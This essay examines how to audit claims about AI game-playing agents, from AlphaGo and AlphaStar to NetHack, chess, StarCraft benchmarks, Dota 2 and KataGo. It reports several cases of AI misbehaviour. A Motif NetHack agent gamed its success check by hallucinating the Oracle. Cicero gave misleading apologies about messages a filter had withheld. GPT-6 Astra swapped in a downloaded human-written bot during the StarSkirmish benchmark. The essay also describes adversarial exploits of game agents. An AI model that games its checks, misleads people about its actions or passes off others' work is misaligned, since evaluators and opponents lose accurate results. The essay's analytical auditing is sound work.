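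Documented cases of speedrunners directly correcting an AI paper are rare, and neither of these cases qualifies. The Atari players came closest because they worked on a question the paper had left open, but they did so on a forum, and the researchers may never have seen their work.

### Moves that looked like errors

Move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol was a shoulder hit by AlphaGo, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone on the side facing the centre. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In *AI Finds A Way*, David Silver of the AlphaGo team recalls that players wondered whether the person placing the stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake. The move also surprised Lucas Baker, who was explaining the match to colleagues at DeepMind's London office. One of them, Marc Lanctot, remembers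 that they spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan was.

An operator's mistake is easy to rule out, because the program's log records the move it chose. The quality of the move is harder to judge. Silver calls it brilliant and credits it with the win, but he helped build AlphaGo, and a player can win despite a bad move. He also says Go players now accept the idea as normal play, which is better evidence. An auditor today could use an independent engine to compare the move with the ones professionals had expected.

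Strange moves can also be bad. AlphaGo lost the fourth game of the match after a series of poor moves, so assuming that a strange move reflects an insight people missed is no safer than assuming it is a mistake.

AlphaGo also played slack moves late in games it was winning, giving away points for no visible reason. A human expert tends to read these as errors because a good player normally takes every point available. But AlphaGo's training rewarded it for winning, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by 50. AlphaGo therefore tried to maximise its probability of winning and ignored its average final margin.

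Suppose it has two moves to choose from:

| | If it wins | If it loses | Chance of winning | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious move | by 20.5 points | by 5.5 points | 90% | 0.90 × 20.5 − 0.10 × 5.5 = 17.9 |
| Quiet move | by 1.5 points | by 3.5 points | 98% | 0.98 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 3.5 = 1.4 |

AlphaGo plays the quiet move, which gives up 16.5 points on average but removes most of the opponent's chances of a comeback. A player who wanted the largest margin would play the ambitious move instead.

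Some slack moves give up points without reducing risk, because a program of this kind has almost no basis for choosing among moves that all win almost every time. An engine such as KataGo, which estimates both the chance of winning and the margin, can help to identify mistakes. If the margin shrinks but the chance of winning holds steady, the move was harmless. If the chance of winning also falls, the move was probably a mistake. Slack moves also make the final margin a poor guide to the difference in strength, because a program that wins by half a point may have been comfortably ahead throughout the game.

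### AlphaStar's extra workers

In StarCraft II, workers collect the resources needed to build everything else. Players usually stop adding workers to a base before it reaches its maximum income, because each new one brings in less than the one before. AlphaStar kept building them, even when this delayed its second base. Irpan, a machine-learning writer who had followed professional StarCraft, discussed the habit soon after AlphaStar's matches against TLO and MaNa were broadcast in January 2019. He pointed out that players had tried building large numbers of workers before, but AlphaStar had taken the idea further.

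He explained the spare workers as insurance against raids. Suppose 16 workers can mine a base at full efficiency and an enemy raid kills four. A player who had 16 loses a quarter of that income, while a player who had 20 still has 16 and loses only the smaller amount the extra four were bringing in. Whether the extra workers are worth building depends on how often raids happen and how much the delay to the next base hurts.

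Irpan thought it was too early to say whether people should copy AlphaStar, so his comments can't show whether professionals later adopted the habit. An auditor could check by counting how many workers professionals had when they started their second base, in replays from before and after the matches. A rise wouldn't prove that they had copied AlphaStar, because changes to the game or the maps could also cause one.

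An auditor with access to AlphaStar could test Irpan's explanation by having the agent play opponents that never raid. If it built just as many workers, that would suggest a fixed habit, but the agent might still have learned that habit because earlier opponents raided constantly.

AlphaStar's preference for Stalkers, fast units that can jump short distances, is easier to explain. MaNa built Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers, but AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers precisely enough to win anyway. Irpan suspected that the strategy might work only with superhuman control, so it could be good for AlphaStar but bad for everyone else.

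Players' willingness to copy an agent is therefore an imperfect test of its ideas. *AI Finds A Way* gives an example from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances in which players write their orders in secret. In a version without talking, Meta's agent Diplodocus often played Germany with an early fleet instead of an army, leaving its border with France weak. The expert Markus Zijlstra thinks that he and other experienced players could improve their average results by copying this opening. He still doesn't play it in full because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in. Poker players did adopt the very large bets of Libratus, an agent that beat top professionals in 2017, although many had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players.

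Some behaviour looks like insight only because the viewer doesn't know what the agent can see. In one game MaNa built Dark Templars, which are nearly invisible, and AlphaStar began building units that can detect them as soon as the Templars came within its range. A person would have had to notice a faint shimmer on the screen, but Irpan points out that AlphaStar's list of units included the Templars. A commentator who didn't know this could easily have praised AlphaStar's alertness.

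The moves and messages in a replay may also not show why an agent acted as it did. Cicero, a later Meta agent that played Diplomacy with conversation, sometimes went silent and then apologised for not having seen a message in time. Its opponents often accepted this as an honest mistake. According to Zijlstra, who helped develop it, Cicero had generated replies, but a filter had rejected them because sending them would have hurt its position.

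### The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to help train a NetHack agent. The model read pairs of messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and chose the more promising message in each pair. The researchers turned these choices into a reward and combined it with the reward for the task.

One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress without learning from human games, but the new agent succeeded about 30 per cent of the time. *AI Finds A Way* later gave the figure as 40 per cent. When the researchers looked at how the agent played, they found that it almost never left the first level.

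The agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen, then killed and ate it. In NetHack, hallucination makes monsters look like random, constantly changing creatures but doesn't change the monsters themselves. The agent then stood near a monster without attacking and tried to survive until it happened to look like the Oracle. The software judging the task checked what appeared on the screen next to the agent, so it recorded a success.

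A NetHack player would notice the problem almost immediately, because the status line shows "Hallu" and the character is still on level 1, where the real Oracle never appears. Somebody who saw only the success rate would have no reason to suspect anything. In this case, the researchers caught the trick themselves and reported it in the same paper.

They also changed parts of the experiment, which helps to explain where the behaviour came from:

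- An agent that trained on the task reward alone didn't find the trick.
- When they reworded the language model's instructions without really changing the meaning, the new agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle as intended.
- When they counted a success only if the agent wasn't hallucinating, their method still worked well, though with a lower success rate.

So the claim that the method made progress on the task was still true in a weaker form. The hallucination trick took skills such as staying alive, recognising the right monster and knowing when to stop fighting, but these did not show that the agent could explore a dungeon.

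*AI Finds A Way* also describes a similar problem that OpenAI's researchers had in Minecraft. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory quickly enough, the item can appear in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. These phantom items counted towards the reward, so the agent collected the reward for a crafting table but then had no real table on which to make a pickaxe. An agent first trained on recordings of the opening minutes of human games didn't have this problem, probably because it had seen people make the tools properly so often.

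Sometimes the play credited to an agent comes from other software. In early experiments with small StarCraft II battles, researchers saw the rewards rise and assumed their agents were learning to fight. When they watched, they found that the agents had run outside the area where the test software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. The researchers fixed this by changing how the test software handled the boundary.

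### Too many wishes

In August 2026, the hobbyist used GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to break NetHack on a public server where other people were playing. The server announces every wish, death and win in a chat channel. A wish gives a player almost any item in the game, and an ordinary game contains few or no wishes.

According to *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things*, players saw a flood of wishes from one account and alerted the developers. One wrote that they didn't understand how it was possible. The developers fixed the flaw during the game, before the hobbyist could use it to reach the even higher score he had planned. He kept what he already had, spent it on summoning and killing valuable monsters, and finished with 29,926,212 points.

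An expert known as Demo, who has won NetHack and its variants about 300 times, had suspected a flaw in that part of the software a year earlier. He also enters the Junethack tournament most years with a run that shows off bugs he has found, so the community already had a tradition of displaying bugs this way. The server's developers credited the hobbyist who reported the flaw and left the score on the leaderboard.

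The players recognised the cheating from the number of wishes and did not need to know how he had done it. The score would have been a much weaker clue, because it was only about four times the average in the sample of human wins that the organisers of the 2021 NetHack contest used, and honest players can score far above average.

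## Is the result new, and is it the agent's own work?

An agent can play well under fair conditions, without hidden help or bugs, and still do nothing that a hobbyist's program couldn't already do. Volunteers have spent years writing programs that play chess and StarCraft, and many publish their source code. An auditor can check whether a laboratory's agent is better than the best of these programs. Public programs also make copying easier to recognise, because anyone can compare the code and regular opponents know how each program plays.

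### A chess network without search

In February 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, which they later revised and renamed *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). They wanted to know how well a neural network could play chess without the search that strong engines rely on.

Their largest network was a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, with 270 million parameters. They trained it in four steps:

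1. They took 10 million games that people had played on Lichess and extracted about 530 million positions.
2. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken 8,864 days if Stockfish had made them one at a time.
3. They converted each evaluation into a chance of winning, w = 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368208·c)), where c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of one pawn gives 59.1 per cent.
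4. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin for a given position and move.

To choose a move, the program has the network judge every legal move, of which there are usually about 30. It plays the one with the highest expected value,

Q = Σ pₖ·zₖ, summed from k = 1 to 128,

where pₖ is the probability that the network gives to bin k and zₖ is the chance of winning that the bin stands for. The program never looks at the opponent's replies. Stockfish did look at them when it produced the training data, so the network learned to estimate the result of a search without carrying it out. The phrase "amortized planning" in the new title refers to this: the expensive planning happens once, before the game.

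The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it didn't simply memorise positions.

### Two ratings for one network

The words "grandmaster level" came from the network's rating on Lichess, where it reached 2895 in blitz (fast games of a few minutes) against human players. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299.

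An Elo rating predicts results only among players who regularly play each other, and people and programs on Lichess mostly play in separate groups. So the gap of almost 600 points between them doesn't measure how much better the programs are. It may also reflect mistakes that programs exploit and people miss in fast games.

The training method may have widened the gap. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, whether it took 2 moves or 20, so training did little to favour quicker mates. The network also sees only the current position, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw, and the researchers had to add a workaround. People who are losing badly often resign before such faults matter, but programs may play on. An auditor could test this explanation by starting games from winning positions and counting how many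 the network fails to win.

The paper also gives the network a rating of 2299 in a tournament of 22,000 games between 11 programs. The researchers set the tournament's scale so that this rating would match the Lichess figure, so it is not independent evidence for that figure. The differences between programs in the tournament are still meaningful.

The 270-million-parameter network was the only program in the comparison that played against people. Its rating of 2895 can't show that it was better than another program, because nobody knows what the others would have scored against the same opponents. The rating does support the narrower claim that a network without search can play fast online games at about the level of a grandmaster.

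### The missing baseline

The first version of the paper went further and described the result, to the best of its authors' knowledge, as "currently the strongest chess engine without explicit search". Its main chess baseline was AlphaZero with the search switched off. Without search, AlphaZero can either play the move to which its policy network assigns the highest probability, or evaluate the position after each legal move and pick the best.

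AlphaZero was an old and fairly small baseline, with 27.6 million parameters, about a tenth as many as DeepMind's new network. A transformer with only 9 million parameters did as well in the tournament, rating 2025 against 1992 for AlphaZero's evaluations. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero had spent years improving on AlphaZero's design, but the first version of the paper left their networks out.

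The Leela team answered two weeks later, on 21 February, with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024). It tested its own networks on 1,000 Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings between 2200 and 2800. A network had to find every move of the solution, although any checkmate counted as correct. The team ran two tests without search:

- In the value test, the software tried each legal move, had the network evaluate the resulting position once, and chose the move that left the opponent worst off. This is close to DeepMind's method.
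- In the policy test, the software simply played the network's favourite move.

Leela's latest networks did significantly better in the value test than DeepMind's largest network. BT4, the newest, solved more puzzles in the policy test than DeepMind's network did by judging every legal move. That comparison favoured DeepMind because, by the team's estimate, a network typically performs about 150 Elo better in the value test than in the policy test.

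The Leela team took the scores for DeepMind's network from a chart in the paper instead of running the network, so the two teams' networks may have been tested on different puzzles. AlphaZero's score in the chart was about the same as that of T30, an early Leela network with the same architecture. This suggests that the two sets of puzzles were about equally hard, so using the chart probably did little harm.

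Small gaps between networks would mean little in a test of this size. The Leela team ranked the networks by their results on puzzles rated 2600 to 2800. If a third of the 1,000 puzzles were in that range and a network solved 80 per cent of them, the 95 per cent range would be about 4 points either way. Puzzles also have a single best line of play, so they are a weaker test of the many quiet positions in a normal game. The team was also defending its own work. The best way to address all three doubts was to have the networks play each other, and DeepMind itself then ran those games.

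### What the revision changed

The later version of the paper adds three forms of Leela to the tournament. In the table, "400 steps" means the program could search for 400 steps before each move.

| Program | Search | Tournament Elo | Lichess Elo against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | none | 1777 | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | none | 1992 | – | 82.0% |
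| Leela, policy only | none | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| DeepMind's largest transformer | none | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value only | none | 2418 | 2318 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero | 400 steps | 2470 | – | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |
| Leela | 400 steps | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |

Leela's value network finished 119 Elo ahead of DeepMind's transformer in the tournament, so it would be expected to score about 66 per cent in a match between them. The two were much closer on Lichess and in the puzzles. Leela's policy network was level with the transformer in the tournament, even though it needs only one evaluation per turn and the transformer needs about 30.

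These results may still understate the volunteers' progress. Ruoss and colleagues used T82, the largest network on Leela's official website, but not BT4, which had done so well in the puzzle test. They do mention a technical report by Leela's developers that compares a newer design with DeepMind's networks. However, Leela's networks, unlike DeepMind's, take the earlier moves of a game as input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the training.

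The revised paper also describes its purpose differently, presenting chess as a case study of how closely a network can imitate a search algorithm. It concludes that the imitation is good but incomplete. The transformer finished 412 Elo behind the version of Stockfish used to train it, which implies an expected score of about 9 per cent against that version. The researchers warn that comparisons with other engines need many caveats, and that some conclusions hold only within their own family of networks.

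DeepMind claimed in the first version of the paper to have the strongest engine without search, though the revised version doesn't list this among its contributions. The tournament contradicts the claim, at least for the Leela network that DeepMind tested.

The fast-game rating against people still stands, as does the finding that a transformer can learn to approximate Stockfish's evaluations well. DeepMind also released the training data, the networks and the code, so outsiders no longer have to read scores off a chart. A laboratory about to call something the strongest of its kind could avoid this sort of dispute by asking the leading volunteer project which version to use as a baseline.

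### Hobbyists' bots in StarCraft

DeepMind chose the baseline for AlphaZero's chess match with Stockfish, and critics complained that it had configured Stockfish badly. A contest avoids this complaint because programmers enter the best versions of their own programs. Such contests have been held for StarCraft: Brood War, the expanded version of the 1998 game, for more than a decade.

Facebook's researchers entered a bot called CherryPi in a 2017 contest, and it finished sixth, behind bots by lone programmers. The result showed that the company hadn't yet caught up with the hobbyists, though one placing can't show what its methods might achieve with more work. Nobody had to argue about which hobbyists to compare it with, because they had all entered the same contest.

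Contests that publish the entrants' source code also make copying easy. Memorial University of Newfoundland, which hosts the annual contest that Churchill organises, offers beginners a complete bot to build on. It asks them to change the bot significantly before entering, because the organisers don't want several copies of one bot competing.

That problem became serious in 2018, when tournaments received a flood of barely altered copies of Locutus, a bot by the programmer Bruce Nielsen. He later wrote Stardust, which many now consider the best Brood War bot. He released it under the MIT licence, which lets people copy and change software freely, but added the condition that nobody may enter a fork (a modified copy) in a StarCraft AI competition without his written consent (bmnielsen, *Stardust*). Nielsen would probably allow forks that play the other two races, but he is much stricter about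 forks that play Protoss, as Stardust does.

### An hour to write a bot

Hobbyists' bots can also be used to measure how well language models write programs. In StarSkirmish, a test by Kai McPheeters, a language model gets one hour to write a C++ bot that plays StarCraft as Protoss. The model writes and compiles the code, has the bot play practice games, reads reports of them and tries to improve the code. Whatever is in its folder after an hour is its final entry.

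McPheeters published one set of results in *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026) on 26 September and another in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026) on 15 October. Each model wrote five bots, but he changed much of the rest in between:

| | September | October |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10 | 9 |
| Opponents written by people | 9 | 10 |
| Simple demonstration bots | 3 | 3 |
| Games between the models' bots | yes | no |
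| Games per pair of bots | 6 | 18 |
| Harness | the same for every model | each company's own |
| Reasoning setting | high | the highest available |
| Score | based on Elo | percentage of games won |
| Leaders | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tied | GPT-6 Astra, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol |

In September McPheeters calculated an Elo rating for each model from its five bots. He used the rating to find the model's average expected score against the 12 opponents, then rescaled the averages so that the weakest demonstration bot scored 0 and Stardust scored 100. Because he fitted all the ratings together, adding new models could shift them. The October method is easier to follow because every bot plays the same 13 opponents and its score is the share of games it wins.

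Claude Opus 5.5 was level with Astra in September and clearly behind it in October. Both had a new harness and a higher reasoning setting in October, so the results don't show that either model changed.

The October scores also seem too high as a measure of how well the models play against serious opponents. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored between 37 and 39. A bot that won every game against the three demonstration bots and lost all its others would score 3/13, or 23. If a model with a score of 38 won all its games against those three, it won only about 19 per cent of its games against the bots people wrote for competitions.

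Against the three strongest of those, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, even Astra's five bots won just 7 per cent of their games, or about 19 of 270. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of roughly 450 points. The result measures what Astra can do in an hour, whereas Nielsen's public record for Stardust shows more than 2,000 changes to the code. McPheeters says the time limit is one reason for the gap, but adds that his matches, on three small maps and against one race, are considerably easier than a real tournament.

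In the logs, the best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents during its hour. Among the better models, Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing these opponents early, while still losing to them. This is only a correlation across nine models, and models that write better code may also choose harder opponents. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

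### The downloaded bot

On 2 October, between the two sets of results, StarSkirmish streamed a contest between Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. Astra was doing badly. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that it downloaded Stardust and tried to use it in place of its own bot. McPheeters said he was restoring Astra's earlier code so that the copy would not contaminate its work, and then let Astra continue.

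The best-known description of the incident is an X post by Rod Breslau, who was watching the stream. He wrote that Astra had kept losing to the human-written bots, "got frustrated", and cheated by downloading one of the highest-ranked. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reproduced the post and used its wording.

McPheeters made his announcement about four hours before Breslau's post, according to the times encoded in X's post identification numbers, so he already knew about the copying when Breslau posted. Kotzer doesn't explain how McPheeters found out. He may have seen the download in the agent's log, or another viewer may have told him.

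Several news sites covered the story, but their reports are not independent confirmations. Kicevski relied on Kotzer's account of the match, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quoted him at length. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) was more careful in calling the switch "alleged". Most of what is known comes from McPheeters and people who watched the stream.

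McPheeters is a good witness to the download and the restored code, because he ran the contest. Nobody has published evidence that Astra was frustrated. The agent's log could show what Astra wrote before it downloaded Stardust, such as a plan to find a stronger bot, but even a complaint about losing would be text from a language model, not proof of a feeling. The order of events is also weak evidence that Astra turned to Stardust because it was losing, since it may have been looking for useful code all along.

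The task was to build a bot. Somebody else's finished bot doesn't qualify, so McPheeters was right to remove it. To call Astra's use of it deliberate cheating, an auditor would also need to know whether the instructions prohibited outside code and whether Astra tried to hide what it had done. A model that openly reports using a public bot hasn't lied, though it has misunderstood or ignored the task.

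Stardust's licence allows anyone to download and study the bot, and StarSkirmish uses it as an opponent. Entering a modified copy in a competition without Nielsen's consent would break his condition. Entering an unchanged copy may not strictly count as forking, but it is even further from what he wanted to allow, and StarSkirmish is limited to Protoss, the race he protects most.

### How the restored bot fared

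Reports of what happened next appear to contradict each other. Kotzer wrote that, a few hours after restoring the code, McPheeters said Astra could now clear top-tier bots. According to Slashdot, McPheeters asked on Sunday, two days after the match, whether Astra could avoid going 0–1000, and two hours later he wrote, "The answer was no."

The two statements are about different times and may be about different opponents. StarSkirmish sorts its practice opponents into tiers, and a bot could beat some upper-tier opponents and still lose every game to another. Slashdot doesn't name the opponent in the Sunday games or say whether Astra was still using the code from Friday.

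An auditor can use the October results to check how consistent the statements are. If Astra's bot had an independent 7 per cent chance of winning each game, it would lose 1,000 in a row with probability 0.93¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10³². So the Sunday games can't have been independent games with that chance of winning. But 7 per cent is an average over three opponents and five bots. Astra could lose every game to one opponent, win 10.5 per cent against each of the other two, and still average 7. Repeated games between the same two programs may also turn out much alike, in which case an auditor would learn little more from 1,000 losses than from the first few.

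Most likely, the restored bot could beat some strong opponents but could not beat at least one other. Citing either post alone as the result of the match would be wrong. To settle the question, an auditor would need a list of the games, with the opponent, map and version of Astra's code for each.

### Checking whose work a program is

A sudden improvement is a good reason to look for copied work. If a bot has been losing all day and then starts to win easily, an auditor should be able to find out why by comparing its code from before and after the change. If the agent's log shows a download, the auditor may not need the comparison.

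Without a log, an auditor can compare the bot's code with that of the strongest public bots, but has to allow for parts that many programs share. Stardust uses BWEM, a library that analyses maps, and a modified version of FAP, which predicts the outcome of battles. StarSkirmish gives every language model both libraries at the start of the hour, so a crude comparison could show a large overlap with Stardust even if the bot's author had never seen Stardust. The auditor should first remove the shared libraries, then look for matching strategy code, unusual names and, above all, the same mistakes.

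If the code is private, the replays may still help. Someone who knows Stardust well could compare when the two bots put up each building, when they attack and how they respond to the same surprise. Similar openings are weak evidence of copying because good players and bots often settle on the same ones, but an identical reaction to a rare situation is much stronger evidence.

In the October version of StarSkirmish, McPheeters turned off the models' web tools and gave them no other internet access. He doesn't mention the Stardust incident there, so it may not have been the reason. A model can't download a rival bot during the hour under this setup, but it may have seen the public code of well-known bots during training and be able to reproduce parts of it from memory. It would still be worth comparing the final code with the code of those bots, even when the log shows that the model wrote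 every line itself.

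## Can players beat it? Open play in Dota 2, StarCraft II and Go

An agent that plays fairly and runs on original code can still have a weakness that an amateur could exploit once somebody has found it. Exhibition matches are a poor way to look for such a weakness because the opponents are usually professionals who have never played the agent before and play it only a few times.

A short run of wins also rules out very little. If an agent has won all n of its games, the highest chance of losing that still fits the result at the 95 per cent level is

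L = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

AlphaStar's ten straight wins against TLO and MaNa put the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its loss rate (L) at 26 per cent. After a 2–0 win, L is 78 per cent. An agent would have to win 299 games in a row to bring L below 1 per cent.

Even thousands of games measure only an agent's average result against the opponents who happened to play it. Suppose an agent wins 99.9 per cent of its games against ordinary play but always loses to one odd strategy, which one opponent in 10,000 tries. Its average win rate is still 99.89 per cent, although anyone who knows the strategy can beat it every time. Researchers call this kind of weakness exploitability, defined as how much more an opponent can gain by playing the best possible reply to the agent than by playing against perfect play. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a game as large as Go, but the results of an opponent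 who wins regularly give a lower limit.

### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one hero. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards the enemy base, and towers defend the route. Professionals sometimes play a one-on-one version, and in August 2017 OpenAI brought a bot for it to The International, the game's world championship.

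According to the scores in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), successive versions of the bot won 26 of 27 games against six current and former professionals over five days. One of the professionals, Sumail, lost 6–0 and called the bot unbeatable, but then won two of three games against the previous day's version.

The bot's one loss among the 27 was to Pajkatt, who bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, unusually early. He drew the bot into a fight and then healed himself. The bot was very good at predicting who would win a fight, but OpenAI had trained it with a fixed list of purchases, and it had never faced an opponent with an early wand. OpenAI added that purchase to the list.

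OpenAI also set up the bot for visitors to the championship, who played more than 1,000 games and could try anything they liked. They found three ways to win:

- A player could attract the bot's creeps just as they appeared and lead them around the map. After a while dozens of creeps were chasing him, and the bot eventually lost its tower.
- Two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, made a player much faster than the bot at the start. He could kill it early and use his lead to kill it again.
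- Several very strong players killed the bot at the start of the game by hitting it with three to five spells in quick succession.

Only the last of these took exceptional skill. Another trick, distracting the bot with couriers (the animals that deliver items), did not work.

OpenAI didn't report how many of the 1,000 games the visitors won, so their results can't be compared with the professionals'. But Sumail's six games revealed none of these weaknesses. OpenAI thought it could fix each one as it had fixed the magic wand problem, by adding the situation to the bot's training. It also recognised that the five-player game would need a system that could handle strange situations it had never seen.

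### The OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI Five, the program for five-a-side Dota 2, controlled each hero with a copy of the same neural network. In August 2018 it won two games against a team of strong players. The humans won the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the bots, according to OpenAI.

On 13 April 2019 a later version beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let anyone play against it online from 18 to 21 April, in an event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) wanted to learn how far people could exploit the bots or otherwise reliably beat them.

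Before the Arena opened, Irpan (2019) predicted in *OpenAI Finals* that the number of attempts would matter more than the players' skill. He expected somebody to find an easy exploit. N0tail, an OG player, thought his team would win at least one of five more games and would win very reliably if it could play 50.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) give the official results in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4 per cent. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games.

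The bots' wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these as wins because the bots never gave up, though they noted that a few teams probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0 per cent. GamesBeat's article *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gave the 4,075 wins, which exclude abandoned games, alongside a rate of 99.4 per cent, which includes them.

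Reports also disagree about how many teams won more than once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) credits one team with ten wins and three others with three in a row. This is inconsistent with the official totals of 42 wins and 29 teams with at least one win, which leave only 13 repeat wins. The team with ten wins had nine of those, leaving four for all the other teams, but three teams with three wins each would need six. The discrepancy may come from different ways of counting a team whose members changed.

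### Luck, skill or a trick?

Most of the 29 teams therefore won only once, and a single win is weak evidence of an exploit. If every team had the same small chance of winning each game, a few dozen of the 3,193 teams would have won at least once by luck.

Luck is a much less likely explanation for ten wins. Suppose the team played 100 games with the average chance of winning each one, 42 in 7,257. The formula that the Minecraft moderators used for Dream's luck gives a probability of about 1 in 2 billion for ten or more wins. Multiplying by 3,193, because any of the teams could have had the lucky streak, raises this only to about 1 in 700,000. A hundred games is a generous assumption, since GamesBeat reports that the most persistent player spent nearly 30 hours in the Arena, and games of Dota 2 usually last about 45 minutes.

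So the team was much better than average, had a good method, or both. GamesBeat doesn't name the team or describe how it played. An auditor would want the replays of all its games, including the losses, to see whether it kept winning the same way.

The first team to beat OpenAI's bots in open play was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, according to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*. The bots had played 459 games by then. After nine teams had won, Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that they had gradually built up resources, taken advantage of every weakness they could find and avoided fair fights, as quoted in Sputnik's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 Video Game Bots Can Beat Top Players But Lose* (2019). He added that some of the weaknesses came from hand-written parts of the program.

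Players shared their findings on Reddit and Discord. They could reuse a successful plan because OpenAI had turned off the bots' learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. Three teams won in the first 1,000 games, according to the same article, so people won about 0.3 per cent of those games and 0.6 per cent of the rest. This is weak evidence that the community was learning, because the early count is small and one team's ten wins make up much of the increase.

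During the Arena, members of OpenAI's Dota team answered players' questions in a Reddit thread started by their colleague nadipity. Their answers explain some of the odd behaviour that players had noticed:

- Hand-written rules, not the neural network, decided when to buy healing items and when to move items in and out of a hero's backpack.
- The bots couldn't see the area covered by Shrapnel, a spell that hurts anyone standing in it. They walked in, took damage and walked out again.
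- They often dropped several wards, which reveal part of the map, on the same spot. The team guessed that they were making room for better items, but wasn't sure.

A replay alone would not have told players which of these faults the network had learned and which came from the software around it.

Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-written bots. The results support him. The 115 people who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat, and most were in the game's top rank. Two of the tricks that visitors used in 2017 had required much less skill.

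But the Arena used a reduced version of the game. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of 117 and couldn't use items that let them control several units at once. This allowed 6,188 possible teams of five, compared with more than 167 million with all the heroes. The bots' style was to attack with all five heroes together. In a Reddit discussion started by gwern, the user aquamarlin391 pointed out that players usually counter this by sending a very mobile hero to destroy undefended buildings elsewhere. The heroes best at this were not among the 17. Another user, atlatic, added that professionals had no reason to practise a version of the game without prize money.

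OpenAI also trained a new agent from scratch for two months, and that agent won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. The Arena supports the claim that very few human teams could beat OpenAI Five at this version of Dota 2 within four days. It doesn't show that a team with more time, or with a copy of the bots to practise against, would have failed.

### AlphaStar's anonymous games

From July 2019, DeepMind tested the revised AlphaStar, with its camera and stricter action limits, on StarCraft II's European ladder, a public ranking that matches players of similar strength. Its opponents had agreed that they might play AlphaStar but weren't told when they did. DeepMind reported in Nature that October that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players.

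The secrecy encouraged people to play as they normally would, so the rating is a fair measure of AlphaStar's strength against typical opponents. But secret matches are a poor test for exploits, because someone who doesn't know he is facing a program has no reason to try something strange and may never meet it again. Players tried to get around this by studying replays and picking out the accounts they believed were AlphaStar's.

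MaNa had shown in his live game that January what a player can do when he knows his opponent is a program. He repeatedly flew a transport with a few troops to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar turned its whole army around, and MaNa used the delay to build a stronger army. A high rating from anonymous games can't show whether the later AlphaStar still had weaknesses like this one.

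### KataGo and the early pass

Researchers claimed that KataGo, the strongest public Go program of its time, had a weakness despite its superhuman play, and Go players checked whether the weakness was real.

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and try to control more of it than their opponent. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Either player can pass, and the game ends after two passes in a row.

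Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe two ways to beat KataGo. They had announced the first in November 2022. To find it, they trained a second program, the adversary, as follows:

1. They gave the adversary a neural network with random settings, so it began with no skill at Go.
2. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.
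3. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position, but the adversary had no access to its internal settings.
4. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones when it was winning often enough.

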